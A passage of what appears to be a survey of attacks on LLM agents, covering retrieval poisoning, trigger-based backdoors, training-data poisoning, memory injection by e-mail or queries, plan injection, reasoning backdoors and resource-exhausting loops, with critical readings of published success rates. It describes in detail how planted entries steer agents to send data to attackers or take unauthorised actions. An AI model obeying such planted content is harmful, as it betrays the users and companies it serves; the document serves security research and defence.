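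The evidence on whether better models resist poisoning is mixed. *Chain-of-Thought Poisoning Attacks against R1-based Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (2025) found that attacks became less effective as models grew from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. Dahal and Xiong found almost no such gain between 8 and 70 billion, where attack success fell from 60% to 57% with one passage and from 96% to 95% with five. All ten models that Zhang and colleagues compared were vulnerable, but Anthropic's Claude was much more resistant than the rest. A model's training may therefore matter more than its size. Dahal and Xiong's October 2026 paper tested Llama models from 2024, so it is weak evidence about the strongest models now in use.

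An agent also rarely searches with the employee's exact words. When Zhang and colleagues had a system rewrite each question to reflect the earlier conversation, the attacks weakened, because the attacker had written the poisoned texts for the original wording. The orchestrator in the office assistant would probably reword questions too, which makes exact targeting harder. But a false account number could still turn up for any question about paying the supplier.

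### AgentPoison and the need for a trigger

The attacker in PoisonedRAG has to predict a question. *AgentPoison* (Chen, Xiang and colleagues, 2024) instead uses a trigger, a short phrase that causes any request containing it to retrieve the poisoned entries.

The attack targets agents that look up earlier tasks and copy how they were solved. The attacker adds a few entries to the record of these tasks, each pairing a request that contains the trigger with a harmful action, such as making a car stop suddenly. A program finds the trigger by changing its words until requests that contain it have vectors close to one another and far from those of ordinary requests. The agent retrieves the k entries closest to each request, so when a request contains the trigger, it retrieves the poisoned entries as examples to follow. It behaves normally on other requests because they are far from the poisoned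 entries.

The attacker must be able to write to part of the store and know the embedding model's parameters, and a user's request must contain the trigger. The attacker may not need the parameters of the exact model the agent uses, because triggers found with one embedding model often worked on others, including one that OpenAI offers only as an online service.

Chen and colleagues tested three agents:

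| Agent | Entries in the store | Poisoned entries | Share poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | About 23,000 | 20 | 0.09% |
| Question answering | About 10,000 | 4 | 0.04% |
| Health records | About 700 | 2 | 0.3% |

The paper's summary gives the poisoned share as under 0.1%, which is true of the first two agents but not the third. It also puts the average attack success rate above 80%, a figure repeated in *SoK*, a survey of attacks on agents (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026). That figure matches the retrieval rate, the share of tests in which every example the agent retrieved was poisoned (81.2%). The end-to-end rate, which counts the final harmful effect, such as a collision, was 62.6%.

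Even 62.6% may overstate the attack's effect. In one set of tests on the health-records agent, running on Llama 3, the agent chose the attacker's action in only 7.7% of the cases where it had retrieved the poisoned entries, but Chen and colleagues counted 68.9% of the tests as end-to-end successes. Some of those successes may have been ordinary mistakes, since the same agent completed only 32.8% of its tasks correctly without an attack. The main results do not include a rate of harmful outcomes without an attack, which would help show how many of the successes the attack caused.

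The trigger is a bigger obstacle in practice, because employees have no reason to type an odd phrase selected by an attacker's program. Zhang and colleagues exclude attackers who can alter users' questions, since they don't count that as data poisoning. An attacker could choose a phrase that people already use, such as a company's name, but such triggers performed much worse in the team's benchmark. When the team adapted AgentPoison to make a system refuse to answer, it succeeded on 99% of Natural Questions queries that contained its specially selected trigger. BadRAG and Phantom, which use fixed triggers, succeeded on 35% and 0%, well below the results in their original papers. AgentPoison's success rate fell to 5% and then 3% on the expanded collections.

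In a multi-agent system, an outsider's e-mail could also supply the trigger, if another agent used the mail-reading agent's summary as a search query. The attack would fail if the summary left the trigger out, but rewording the trigger would not necessarily stop it. When Chen and colleagues paraphrased the trigger for the driving agent, the attack's end-to-end success rate dropped only from 56.8% to 49.7%.

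### Poisoned training data

Developers first pretrain a model on a very large body of general text, and may then fine-tune it on a smaller set of examples for particular kinds of work. An attacker who gets poisoned examples into either stage can create a backdoor in the model. The company cannot find the backdoor by searching its own documents, and deleting the poisoned examples does not remove it from a model already trained on them.

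*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) pretrained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters and found that about 250 poisoned documents compromised them to a similar degree at every size. The largest had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Smaller experiments found the same pattern in fine-tuning. Researchers had previously assumed that an attacker needed to control a certain percentage of the training text, which would make larger models harder to poison because they train on more text.

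A fixed number makes the attack more practical, since one person could publish 250 web pages. But those pages must end up in the training set, so an attacker would have to publish more if the developer's filters removed some. The largest model tested was small by commercial standards, and the result may not hold for much bigger ones. Zou and colleagues point out that a company's model is difficult to poison if it comes from a large developer, because the attacker has to get into that developer's training data.

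A backdoored model must also encounter the trigger and respond by misusing a tool before it can do harm as an agent. The trigger is easier to deliver than AgentPoison's because it does not have to influence retrieval. It could be anywhere in the context, including an e-mail from a stranger. Yang and colleagues cite experiments in which agents running on backdoored models carried out the attacker's action at high rates and still did their normal work well. A company that tested such an agent only on everyday tasks would have no reason to suspect it.

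Poison can also enter training through agents. Developers can record a capable agent, the teacher, as it works through tasks, and train a cheaper student model on the recordings, known as traces. If the teacher reads a web page with an injected instruction and obeys it, the trace becomes a training example in which obeying that instruction is a correct way to do the task. The attacker needs no access to the training set, because the developer adds the trace. The 250-document result does not show how many tainted traces it would take to change a student's behaviour. The number probably depends on how often the same instruction and response recur, and on whether the developer discards traces in which the teacher did something the user had not asked for.

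## How can an attacker plant a lasting entry in an agent's memory?

Agents write their own memories, so an attacker who cannot write to the memory store directly has to get an agent to save something false during its normal work. AgentPoison skipped this step by assuming the attacker had write access. The attacks below need only a user account or the ability to send the agent an e-mail or a document.

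### The memory cycle

Suppose a stranger e-mails the office assistant to say that Anna, who handles the company's contracts, has a new e-mail address. The address belongs to the stranger. Memory works in a cycle of writing, storing, retrieving and acting, and the attack has to survive all four steps:

1. The mail-reading agent decides that the new address is worth remembering and writes it down.
2. The memory system stores the entry. Depending on its design, it may shorten the text, merge it with what it already holds about Anna, or later delete it.
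3. Ten days later, an employee asks the assistant to send Anna a draft contract. The assistant searches its memory for Anna and places the false entry in its context.
4. The assistant sends the draft to the false address.

Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, describe the cycle with two equations:

M′ = M ∪ W(U, M)

y = G(U′, R(U′, M′))

In the first equation, M is the memory before the attack, and U is everything the assistant receives in that session, including the stranger's e-mail. W is whatever writes new memories, and M′ is the memory afterwards. In the second equation, U′ is the employee's later request, R selects memories that fit it, and the model G produces the response y. The stranger controls one part of U and nothing in the second equation, so the false address can influence y only through M′.

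The assistant has little reason to doubt the entry when it retrieves it. Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* that agents typically save whatever the model selects without a further check, and that current systems have no robust way to track where an entry came from. After ten days, the assistant therefore cannot reliably tell whether a notice came from Anna or from a stranger.

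### Four channels into memory

Dash and colleagues identify four channels through which agents write to long-term memory. The channels differ in what triggers the write and who decides the entry's content.

| Channel | What starts the write | What decides the content | How Anna's false address could get in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit instruction | Text that tells the agent to remember something | The text itself | The e-mail asks the assistant to remember the new address |
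| Standing policy | Any content the agent reads during a task | The model, following a developer's rule such as "save relevant information" | The e-mail mentions the new address as a fact |
| Summary of a long session | A full context or the end of a session | The model, as it summarises | Several messages in a thread repeat the new address |
| Experience turned into a procedure | A task that the agent has completed | The model, as it writes up the steps | The assistant sends a report to the false address and saves that as a step |

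Only the first channel requires text that looks like a command. In the second, the attacker relies on a vague rule. A developer would want the assistant to save a colleague's new address, so the model has to distinguish a genuine address from a false one.

The third channel is compaction, in which the agent condenses the conversation and saves the result when its context fills up. Models tend to treat repetition as a sign of importance, so a claim that appears several times is more likely to survive. An outsider can also make compaction happen sooner by sending long messages.

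In the fourth channel, the agent itself writes a skill, which Dash and colleagues argue can strengthen an attack over time. Some agents revise their skills after each use and keep the steps that ran without an error. Sending a report to the wrong address causes no error, so the agent would treat that step as proven and might build later steps on it.

### Planting false reasoning as an ordinary user

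*Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) showed that a user can poison an agent's memory by asking it questions. The attack, MINJA, assumes that the agent keeps one memory for all its users. The attacker cannot edit the memory directly or change what other people type.

The agents that MINJA attacks, like AgentPoison's targets, use records of similar past requests as worked examples. Each record holds a request and the reasoning that led to the answer, and MINJA plants records with wrong reasoning.

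In one test, the attacker wants a medical agent to answer questions about patient A with data from patient B. The ideal memory record would pair an ordinary question about A with reasoning that looks up B. An agent would not normally reason this way, so the attacker supplies a false link between the two, which Dong and colleagues call a bridging step, such as a claim that A's data is now stored under B's number.

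The attacker first asks a question about A and adds an explanation that leads the agent to write the bridging step itself. The attacker then repeats the question with shorter and shorter explanations. Each time, the agent retrieves its own earlier records and copies their reasoning, so it needs less prompting. The final stored question contains no explanation and closely resembles what a real user would ask about A, so the agent is likely to retrieve it.

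Dong and colleagues tested three agents, one for health records, one for online shopping and one for multiple-choice questions. For each combination in the table, they tried nine pairs of a victim term and a target, such as two patients or two products. The attacker used 10 or 15 questions per pair, mixed with 30 or 50 unrelated requests from other users. Dong and colleagues then asked new questions that contained the victim term.

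| Agent and what the attacker swaps | Model | Injection success | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health records, patients | GPT-4 | 95.6% | 57.0% |
| Health records, medications | GPT-4 | 98.5% | 90.0% |
| Shopping, products | GPT-4 | 96.3% | 77.4% |
| Shopping, products | GPT-4o | 99.3% | 98.9% |
| Multiple choice, answers | GPT-4 | 100% | 68.9% |
| Multiple choice, answers | GPT-4o | 100% | 68.9% |

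The paper's overall figures of 98.2% for injection success and 76.8% for attack success are the averages of these six rows. An injection counted as successful if the agent produced the attacker's reasoning in reply to an attack question. The health and multiple-choice agents saved every record automatically, so any such reasoning was also stored. The shopping agent saved only tasks that the user judged successful, but this gives little protection when the attacker is the user making that judgement.

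The attack success rate is the share of later questions that the agent answered with the attacker's reasoning. It already accounts for failed retrievals, but it measures the effect of a campaign of 10 or 15 questions, each repeated with shorter explanations. The chance that a single planted record will mislead someone could be much lower.

The memories were also nearly empty. The health agent began with four records and the others with none, so malicious records had few competitors. Dong and colleagues also tested three pairs per task with 100 unrelated requests instead of 25. Attack success fell from 68.9% to 31.1% on patient records but only from 95.6% to 88.9% on medications, and it barely changed in shopping. They suggest that questions about different patients are short and look alike, so records about other patients can displace the malicious ones. The memory of a company's agent could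 hold far more than 100 records after a few months.

Staff would be unlikely to notice the attack from how well the agents handle unrelated requests. Performance on these fell by less than two percentage points for the health and shopping agents, but by ten points for the multiple-choice agent.

In the office assistant, an employee could use this method to plant the false address for Anna if everyone shares one memory. If each employee has a separate memory, the attacker would first have to take over someone's account.

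### Planting a false fact by e-mail

An outsider can send mail to the office assistant, even though they cannot hold a series of conversations with it. Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026), in *When Agents Remember Too Much*, built an attack called GhostWriter that uses this route. One of their examples is a false change of address for a colleague. They assume that the assistant automatically processes new e-mails and calendar invitations and saves information from them, so the victim does not have to open the message.

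Torres and colleagues wrote 16 attack scenarios. In some, the attacker wants the assistant to rely on false information or reveal private details. In others, the assistant secretly copies messages to an outsider or takes actions the user has not authorised, such as sending mail without review. Each scenario uses one malicious message and a later innocent request. The attacker rewords the message to resemble typical staff requests so that the assistant is more likely to retrieve the planted entry. The attacker used a different embedding model from the agents', so the method does not require knowing which one the company uses.

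This time, the agents already had memories when the attacks began. Each had processed 32 e-mails and calendar events from a simulated five-day working week, and Torres and colleagues restored this state for each scenario. Some events corrected earlier ones, for example by moving a client demonstration to a new date. An assistant has to accept genuine changes like these to be useful, so it cannot defend itself by ignoring every message that contradicts its memory.

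They paired each of five memory designs (A-Mem, Mem0, ExpeL, Letta and MemoryOS) with each of four models and ran every scenario five times on each pairing. One model, Llama 3.1 8B, ran on their own machine. The others were smaller commercial models: Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek's V4 Flash and OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini. On average, the agents stored the malicious content in about 98% of trials and acted on it in about 60%.

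Three of the five designs stored the message every time. The exceptions were Mem0 and ExpeL, which rewrite what they read before saving it. Mem0 extracts facts, and ExpeL records how the agent carried out a task. Either process can drop the part of the message that the attack needs. *MemPoison* (2026) describes the same problem for attacks that use a trigger. The rewriting step may discard the trigger or save it separately from the malicious content, so the agent retrieves a harmless fragment. Rewriting is more likely to change longer triggers.

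Rewriting also made the surviving entries harder to find. With GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek, the agents retrieved the malicious entry about 94% of the time. For Mem0 and ExpeL, the rate fell as low as 57% with Gemini and 65% with Llama, because these models rewrote entries less accurately, so the entries matched the later request less closely. This protection is accidental, and a model that summarises e-mails more accurately would presumably also preserve more of the attack.

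It is unclear whether the 60% activation rate includes trials in which the agent failed to retrieve the entry. Torres and colleagues describe it as the rate "after retrieval", which suggests that it does not. But they attribute another attack's low activation rate to low retrieval, which would make no sense if the rate left out failed retrievals. If the 60% does leave them out, an agent that retrieves 94% of malicious entries would act on about 0.94 × 0.60 = 56% of those it had stored, and one that retrieves 57% would act on about 34%. The ambiguity therefore matters most for the designs that rewrite content.

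ExpeL was the hardest design to exploit, with activation rates between 28% and 63%. It treats memories as examples of past work and gives them less authority than facts. But under ordinary prompt injection attacks, it followed a standard injected command 92% of the time. MemoryOS with Llama also had a low activation rate, 42%, but that is little evidence of security because the combination often failed to carry out the user's task.

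The attacker's tone affected some goals more than others. Torres and colleagues wrote each message in two styles, one that gives orders and one that states false facts or makes polite requests. The second style was much worse at getting assistants to exceed their authority, since they could treat a suggestion as optional. A false address doesn't need an order, because an assistant that accepts it as true will use it when carrying out the employee's own request.

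They also tried saving a standard prompt injection from AgentDojo, a benchmark for attacks on agents. The agents stored it about as often as their own messages but acted on it in at most 16.7% of later trials. The injection wasn't tailored to match a later request, so the result mainly shows how much an attacker gains by writing a message that later requests are likely to retrieve.

### Agents that save and recall more

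GhostWriter succeeded against designs that save almost everything. Some agents are more selective, and Dash and colleagues compared two that differ in how they save memories: OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, and Hermes, an agent from the company Nous Research that can write its own skills. Both ran on OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B with their default memory settings.

The benchmark, MPBench, has 3,240 test cases. In each, the agent performs a task that involves malicious content, and a second model checks whether the agent saved what the attacker wanted. The agent then receives a related request in a new session, and the second model judges whether the malicious entry influenced the agent's response.

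Dash and colleagues report two rates. Their attack success rate is the share of cases in which the agent saved the malicious entry, a step Dong and Torres would call injection. Their retrieval success rate (RSR) is the share of those saved cases in which the entry influenced the later session. Despite its name, the RSR covers both retrieving the entry and acting on it. Multiplying the two rates gives the share of all cases in which the attack worked from start to finish, shown in the "Overall" columns below.

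| Attack class | OpenClaw: saved | OpenClaw: used if saved | OpenClaw: overall | Hermes: saved | Hermes: used if saved | Hermes: overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct command to remember | 18.3% | 44.2% | 8.1% | 42.7% | 86.3% | 36.8% |
| Command that waits for the user to say yes | 67.9% | 13.8% | 9.4% | 76.0% | 92.8% | 70.5% |
| Repeated claim in a long session | 45.1% | 11.3% | 5.1% | 85.2% | 69.9% | 59.5% |
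| False fact that fits the saving policy | 8.3% | 5.9% | 0.5% | 64.5% | 42.1% | 27.2% |
| False record of a past task | 31.7% | 11.7% | 3.7% | 73.3% | 35.5% | 26.0% |
| Harmful step in a new skill | n/a | n/a | n/a | 58.3% | 61.7% | 36.0% |
| Average | 34.3% | 17.4% | 5.3% | 66.7% | 64.7% | 42.7% |

(OpenClaw does not write its own skills.)

About 5% of attacks work against OpenClaw and about 43% against Hermes. The paper's headline figures are an attack success rate of 50.46% and an RSR of 41.05%, each averaged across the two agents. Multiplying these averages gives an overall rate of about 21%, which doesn't match either agent.

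Dash and colleagues attribute the gap to memory design. Hermes has a looser rule about what to save than OpenClaw and starts summarising after only 2,200 characters. It also copies its saved memories into its standing instructions at the start of each session, whereas OpenClaw reads its memory only when the model decides to search it. A malicious entry in Hermes's memory is therefore always in the context. Hermes's memory features help it with long projects, but they also help an attacker.

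How often an agent saves malicious commands can be a misleading measure of the danger. OpenClaw saved the delayed commands nearly four times as often as the direct ones, but it acted on the delayed ones so rarely that the two attacks were almost equally effective.

Anna's false address belongs to the fourth class, a plausible fact with no command. These attacks worked 27.2% of the time on Hermes and almost never on OpenClaw, far below GhostWriter's results. Several differences between the experiments could explain the gap. Most of GhostWriter's targets saved incoming messages without evaluating them, while OpenClaw's model had to choose which facts to keep. Torres and colleagues also tuned their messages for retrieval, whereas Dash and colleagues generated theirs from templates.

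MPBench also simplifies how content arrives. It placed malicious text from e-mails, web pages and Slack messages next to the user's request, with a label marking it as untrusted external data. The label may have made the model more careful than it would be with a real inbox. The results cover only one model. Each agent had one user, so the tests did not cover memory shared by several people or agents.

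### What brings a planted entry back

Pulipaka and colleagues measured how much the subject of a later request affects whether an agent retrieves a planted entry. They tried to make six current assistants save false memories about the user by hiding instructions in documents such as news articles, legal filings and code. In new sessions, they then tested requests related and unrelated to the false memory. The results below are for memories meant to change the agent's actions, such as where it uploads files. In these tests, a separate model chose which memories to retrieve.

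| Measure, lowest to highest model | Related request | Unrelated request |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant retrieved the false memory | 94–98% | 13–18% |
| Assistant acted on it, once in the context | 60–89% | 6–17% |
| Whole attack succeeded | 3–66% | 0–5% |

The wide range in the last row comes largely from the first step of the cycle. When the assistants controlled their own memory, GPT-5.4 saved 97% of these false memories and Claude Sonnet 4.6 saved 6.5%. Claude often explicitly refused to save them, but once a false memory was in its context, Claude acted on it in 60% of related sessions.

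The injection rate depends on the software around the model as well as on the model itself. Pulipaka and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 saved nearly every false memory about the user's preferences when documents and memory tools appeared in the format of OpenAI's products, and fewer when they appeared in the formats of Anthropic or Google.

Pulipaka and colleagues also tried 25 attacks by hand on the live web versions of three assistants. The attacks planted a memory 24 times in ChatGPT, 24 times in Claude and 22 times in Kimi. All 25 attacks had already worked in the laboratory, so the results show that they can work on real products, but not how often a new attempt would succeed. Claude's result would be misleading on its own, because its rate in the main experiment was much lower.

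### Delayed activation

Attacks through memory can work on models that resist the same attack when it is immediate. *Plant, Persist, Trigger* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared the two. In the immediate version, the attack has to succeed during the same request in which the agent reads the malicious content. In the delayed version, the agent reads the content during one request, and a harmless second request triggers the attack. Li and colleagues simulated the agent's tools with a language model and used fixed rules to check whether the harmful action had taken place.

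The experiments used three kinds of planted content. The first is a hidden instruction for the agent to do something harmful later. The second is a variant in which the agent first asks the user for details the attacker lacks, such as the name of a private file store. The third replaces a correct fact with a false one. The table gives averages over seven models.

| Planted content | Immediate attack | Delayed attack through memory |
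|---|---|---|
| Instruction for later | 8.8% | 32.4% |
| Instruction to ask for missing details first | 0.5% | 31.5% |
| False fact | 14.1% | 40.7% |

The averages combine very different results from individual models. Delayed instructions worked 80.2% of the time on Gemini 3 Flash and 3.7% of the time on Qwen3.5-Flash. Resistance to immediate attacks also did not reliably predict resistance to delayed ones. GPT-5.4 followed only 3.7% of immediate instructions but 35.2% of those that came back through memory. The benchmark excludes tasks that agents could not complete even when the user asked for the harmful action directly, so it measures susceptibility only among feasible attacks.

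False facts may work well because they do not require the agent to do anything unusual. Li and colleagues describe an agent that manages an online shop. In the immediate attack, the agent asked the user for confirmation before deleting a product. In a delayed version, the conversation history carried the false fact. When the user asked the agent to remove a discontinued product, it deleted the one whose number the attacker had supplied. The user had asked for a deletion. Similarly, an employee who asks the office assistant to e-mail Anna does want it to send an e-mail, so a check that compares the action with the request would find nothing wrong unless it also checked the address.

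Li and colleagues also tested whether an attack fades with time by adding up to 20 requests between the planting and the trigger. The success rate fell from 62.7% to 40.7% when the false fact was only in the conversation history, compared with a drop from 68.5% to 63.1% when it was in a skill. Attacks stored in memory also faded less than those in the conversation history. A gap of 20 requests is short for an office, where Anna might not receive a contract for weeks. *Injection-Execution Dissociation* (2026) separates the stages more strictly, with two ordinary sessions between planting the instruction and triggering it. The agent starts each session without the earlier conversation, so only memory can carry the attack forward.

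Li and colleagues repeated the attack in OpenCode, using real files, databases and web requests in isolated workspaces, to check that their results did not depend on simulated tools. The attack succeeded in 40.0% of tasks with Qwen3.5-Plus and 39.3% with DeepSeek-V3.2. These figures combine attacks through conversation history, memory and skills. All the tasks used invented data.

An attack that fails at first can still succeed later. If the office assistant happens to use Anna's real address the first time, the false one is still in its memory for the next contract. Li and colleagues tried another trigger in a fresh session in cases where the agent had saved the malicious content but the first trigger had failed. For instructions stored in the memory of Qwen3.5-Plus, the total success rate rose from 41.0% to 85.6%, so about three quarters of the failures succeeded on the next attempt. For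 false facts it rose from 60.7% to 94.3%. The smaller Qwen3.5-Flash was more resistant, but its rate for false facts still doubled, from 27.6% to 57.1%. Most experiments on memory test each planted entry with a single later request, so they may understate the risk from an entry that stays in place.

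## How can an attacker change an agent's reasoning or plan?

When the office assistant gets a request that takes several steps, its orchestrator first writes a plan. If the request is to renew a supplier's contract, the plan might be to find the old contract, compare prices, get a manager's approval and send a reply. The plan is ordinary text in the orchestrator's context, and the orchestrator may revise it after each step.

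An attack belongs to the reasoning layer when it works mainly by changing the agent's goal, its plan or an intermediate step. The malicious text may arrive by e-mail, but the company has to correct the plan to stop the attack.

For example, an employee might ask an assistant to compare three suppliers' quotes and recommend one. In an ordinary prompt injection, one supplier hides an instruction in its quote to forward the other two quotes, and the assistant does so even though the employee never asked it to. In a reasoning-layer attack, the supplier instead falsely writes that the company's purchasing policy ranks quotes by length of warranty. The assistant believes this and recommends the quote with the longest warranty, so it does the employee's task but uses the attacker's criterion.

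*Reasoning Hijacking* (2026) tested attacks that supply false criteria in this way. The user's goal stays the same, so a defence that checks whether the agent has departed from that goal can miss the attack. The experiments covered only classification tasks, such as detecting spam, so the results may not carry over to planning.

### False premises

A false premise can make a harmful plan look sensible. If a supplier falsely claims that a contract will lapse at midnight unless the company accepts new terms, accepting them immediately looks like the right decision.

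*Stop Fixating on Prompts* (Mao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes JailAgent, an attack that puts false premises into agents' memories. The attacker can read the memory store and add a few entries, but cannot change the user's request or access the agent's model. The attacker uses a separate model to estimate which words in a request most influence the answer, then ties misleading entries to those words so that the agent retrieves the entries.

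The table shows the results on GPT-5 for two of the three agents tested. At least five people reviewed the log of each run to decide whether the attack had changed the agent's behaviour as intended.

| Test set | Agent retrieved planted text | Attack succeeded (human review) | Tasks correct without attack | Tasks correct under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StrategyQA (general questions) | 72% | 66% | 81% | 80% |
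| MMLU (exam questions) | 70% | 66% | 72% | 72% |
| HotpotQA (multi-step questions) | 36% | 33% | 41% | 42% |
| MIMIC-III (health records) | 66% | 57% | 57% | 56% |
| eICU (health records) | 91% | 89% | 46% | 45% |
| TREQS (health records) | 68% | 62% | 50% | 47% |

The success rate is close to the retrieval rate in every row, so the main obstacle was getting the agent to retrieve the planted text. The last two columns are also close, because Mao and colleagues designed the attack to disturb the agent's reasoning while leaving its final answer correct. In one example, an agent had to name the tool a person was using in a video. The planted entry claimed the person was using a mysterious tool that appeared in none of the frames. The agent speculated about this tool at length and then correctly chose the rake, and the run counted as a successful attack.

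These rates therefore measure disturbed reasoning, which may not harm the user. Disturbed reasoning matters more when an intermediate step is an action, such as sending a file. Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty (2026), in *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems*, point out that checking the final answer would not reveal such a problem. They used generative AI to help compile their list of threats and did not test this one.

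*PlanFlip* (Wang, 2026) attacked the plan in a system of three agents that all used the same model. A planner wrote the steps, an executor carried them out, and a critic judged whether the plan still served the user's goal. The tasks were a financial report, medical information, coding help and a travel plan. Wang disguised malicious text as a document or tool result and added it to the planner's context before the planner began. The text replaced the goal, changed the order of priorities, stated false facts or redefined the planner's role.

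With GPT-5, the reported success rate was 90% for replacing the goal and 40% for false facts, the lowest of the four. But Wang counted an attack as successful if the critic labelled the plan as drifting from the goal or unsafe, so the 40% is the share of plans the critic caught. An attacker would care more about the other 60%, but the measure cannot separate harmful plans the critic missed from plans the attack failed to change.

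This also weakens Wang's claim that more capable models are more vulnerable. Of the nine models, GPT-5 had the highest attack success rate, but it was also its own critic, and a better critic would flag more bad plans.

GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B had the opposite result. Their critics flagged at most 5% of plans for any attack, although the plans differed substantially from those written without one. Wang argues that a critic built on the same model as the planner has the same blind spot. Two judges that used other models found that the plans had moved away from the goal, which supports this explanation. However, the main results don't show how much two plans for the same task differ without an attack, so some of the change could be ordinary variation. DeepSeek-R1's plans did not change under any attack. Wang attributes this to its step-by-step reasoning, but a score of exactly zero is surprising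 for a model that writes free text and could reflect a measurement problem.

An attack can change an agent's plan without causing harm. *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (2026), a survey of attacks on robots and similar systems, recommends checking whether the attack replaced a critical subtask, whether the agent can carry out the new plan, and whether doing so produces the result the attacker wanted.

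There is some evidence that false premises can lead agents to take harmful actions. Shahriar and colleagues cite a 2025 attack on agents that maintain computer systems. The attacker planted misleading records in the monitoring data that the agents use to diagnose faults, and succeeded 90% of the time on average with GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. The attack also evaded three prompt-injection detectors. Robots have a similar weakness because their planners work from a text description of the surroundings. *Breaking Planner Integrity Boundary* (2026) considers an attacker who can change part of that description but not the user's instruction, the planner or the physical world. The robot could then make a plan that is reasonable given the false description but wrong for its actual surroundings.

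### Edits to a stored plan

An attacker who can write to an agent's stored plan can change it directly, without having to get the planner to change it. Patlan, Hebbar and colleagues (2025) call this plan injection in *Context manipulation attacks*. They tested it on Agent-E, a web agent in which a planner writes a list of subtasks and a second agent carries them out in a browser. After each step, the planner compares progress with the stored plan and decides what to do next.

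The attacker can add text to the stored plan but cannot change the user's request, the web pages or the agent's standing instructions. Patlan and colleagues suggest that an attacker could get this access through poorly protected files on the user's device, a cloud service that stores the agent's context, or a malicious browser extension. An outsider who can only send e-mail has much less access.

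The planner often rejected steps that had nothing to do with the task. When the attacker wanted the user's private data, adding an unrelated step never worked, while adding a step on the same topic as the task worked 35.6% of the time. The most successful version, which worked 53.3% of the time, led from the task to the theft through a series of plausible steps. For a user looking for a recipe, the altered plan first searched for nearby restaurants that serve the dish, then looked up the user's address to find the closest one, and finally sent the address to the attacker's site.

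The attack's success also depended heavily on the attacker's aim. When the injected step fitted the topic, Agent-E gave the attacker's opinion 94.7% of the time but the attacker's false fact only 18.7% of the time. A planner can check a false fact against the model's existing knowledge, but an opinion question has no correct answer to check against.

Patlan and colleagues then compared plan injection with ordinary prompt injection on 45 web tasks, again trying to steal private data. They also tested Browser-use, an agent without a separate planner, by editing its memory. Without defences, every attack succeeded more than 80% of the time. They added safety rules to the agents' instructions and put markers around web content to identify it as data. In Agent-E, these defences made prompt injection succeed far less often, but the chained plan injection still worked 46% of the time. In Browser-use,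 the chained memory edit still worked 63% of the time.

The markers covered only web content, so they did not identify the altered plan as untrusted. The defences therefore left the plan unprotected, and the experiment does not show how the attack would fare against a defence that checks the plan for changes. The gap between the two agents is also hard to interpret because there were only 45 tasks and the attacker edited different things in each. Both agents used GPT-4o, and Patlan and colleagues expect stronger reasoning models to be more resistant.

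An attacker could also cut a plan short. If the office assistant wrongly concludes that a contract renewal is complete, it may skip the manager's approval. *Adversarial Attacks in Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines* (2026) points out that nothing outside the model forces an agent to finish the steps in its plan, and found plans cut short in 56 recorded runs (38.1%). In one run, after the first search failed, the agent guessed an answer and skipped the other five steps. The 38.1% seems to describe how agents behave without an attacker, not how often attacks succeed, but it suggests that it takes little to make an agent stop early.

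Fixing the plan before the agent reads any outside content prevents these edits. But *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) describes how an attacker could arrange a web page so that the agent takes a harmful branch of the fixed plan.

### Backdoors in the chain of reasoning

Models often solve a problem by writing out intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought. A reasoning backdoor adds a wrong step to the chain when a trigger appears. Suppose the office assistant has to price 12 chairs at $40 each. It should write 12 × 40 = 480 and stop. If the trigger appears, the backdoor makes it add a 10% handling charge that no supplier quoted, for a total of $528. Each calculation is correct, so a check of the arithmetic alone would miss the error.

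BadChain, which Xiang and colleagues introduced in 2024, creates this behaviour without changing the model's parameters. The attacker adds a trigger and a wrong reasoning step to some of the worked examples in the model's context. When a later question contains the trigger, the model copies the wrong step. The backdoor in DarkMind, from 2025, responds to something in the model's own reasoning rather than to a trigger in the question, so an ordinary request can activate it.

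Mao and colleagues more recently tested BadChain as a comparison for JailAgent. On GPT-5, BadChain succeeded in 27% to 75% of cases across the six test sets in the table above. It also reduced the share of correct answers by 4 to 12 percentage points, which would make it easier to notice than JailAgent. Mao and colleagues had little reason to optimise a competing attack, so BadChain may be somewhat stronger than these figures suggest. An attacker would also need a way to deliver the examples, which in the office assistant could be a malicious skill that contains them.

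### Loops and excessive reasoning

An attacker can try to waste an agent's time and money by giving its model a problem that makes it reason at great length, or by getting the agent to repeat its steps. *Beyond Content Safety* (2026) classes both as denial-of-service attacks on reasoning, and cites ThinkTrap and BadThink as evidence that such attacks can affect commercial services.

Loops become expensive quickly because the model usually reads its whole context at every step. If each step adds t tokens, the total number of tokens the model reads over n steps is:

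t + 2t + … + nt = t × n(n + 1) / 2

If each step adds 1,000 tokens to the text the model rereads, a 10-step task uses 55,000 tokens and a 100-step task uses 5.05 million, about 92 times as many. Many providers charge less for text the model has already processed, which reduces the extra cost. A company can also limit the number of steps, but the agent may then stop before it finishes the task, which could be what the attacker wanted.

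*Chaining Skills to Hijack LLM Agents* (2026) includes an attack called Work Loop, in which several skills together make an agent repeat work. A program generates sets of skills, tries them in an isolated environment and revises them based on whether the attack worked and whether the agent still completed its normal task. An attack that meets both criteria is hard to notice because the user gets a useful result and only the bill is unusual. The experiments start with the malicious skills already available to the agent.

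The best numbers come from AgentDoS, a program that searches agent software for inputs that exhaust its resources. According to Shahriar and colleagues, it found 36 previously unknown flaws in 16 of 20 popular open-source agents, and 15 of the flaws now have entries in the public register of software vulnerabilities. This is good evidence that many agents manage resources badly, but it doesn't show how often a malicious document would make a well-designed agent loop, or how many resources the loop would use.

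Loops could be harder to stop when several agents work together. An orchestrator might keep sending a report back to the coding agent for correction without any agent exceeding its limit for a single assignment. Baek and colleagues list only single-agent experiments on this type of attack.

### A harmful plan made of permitted steps

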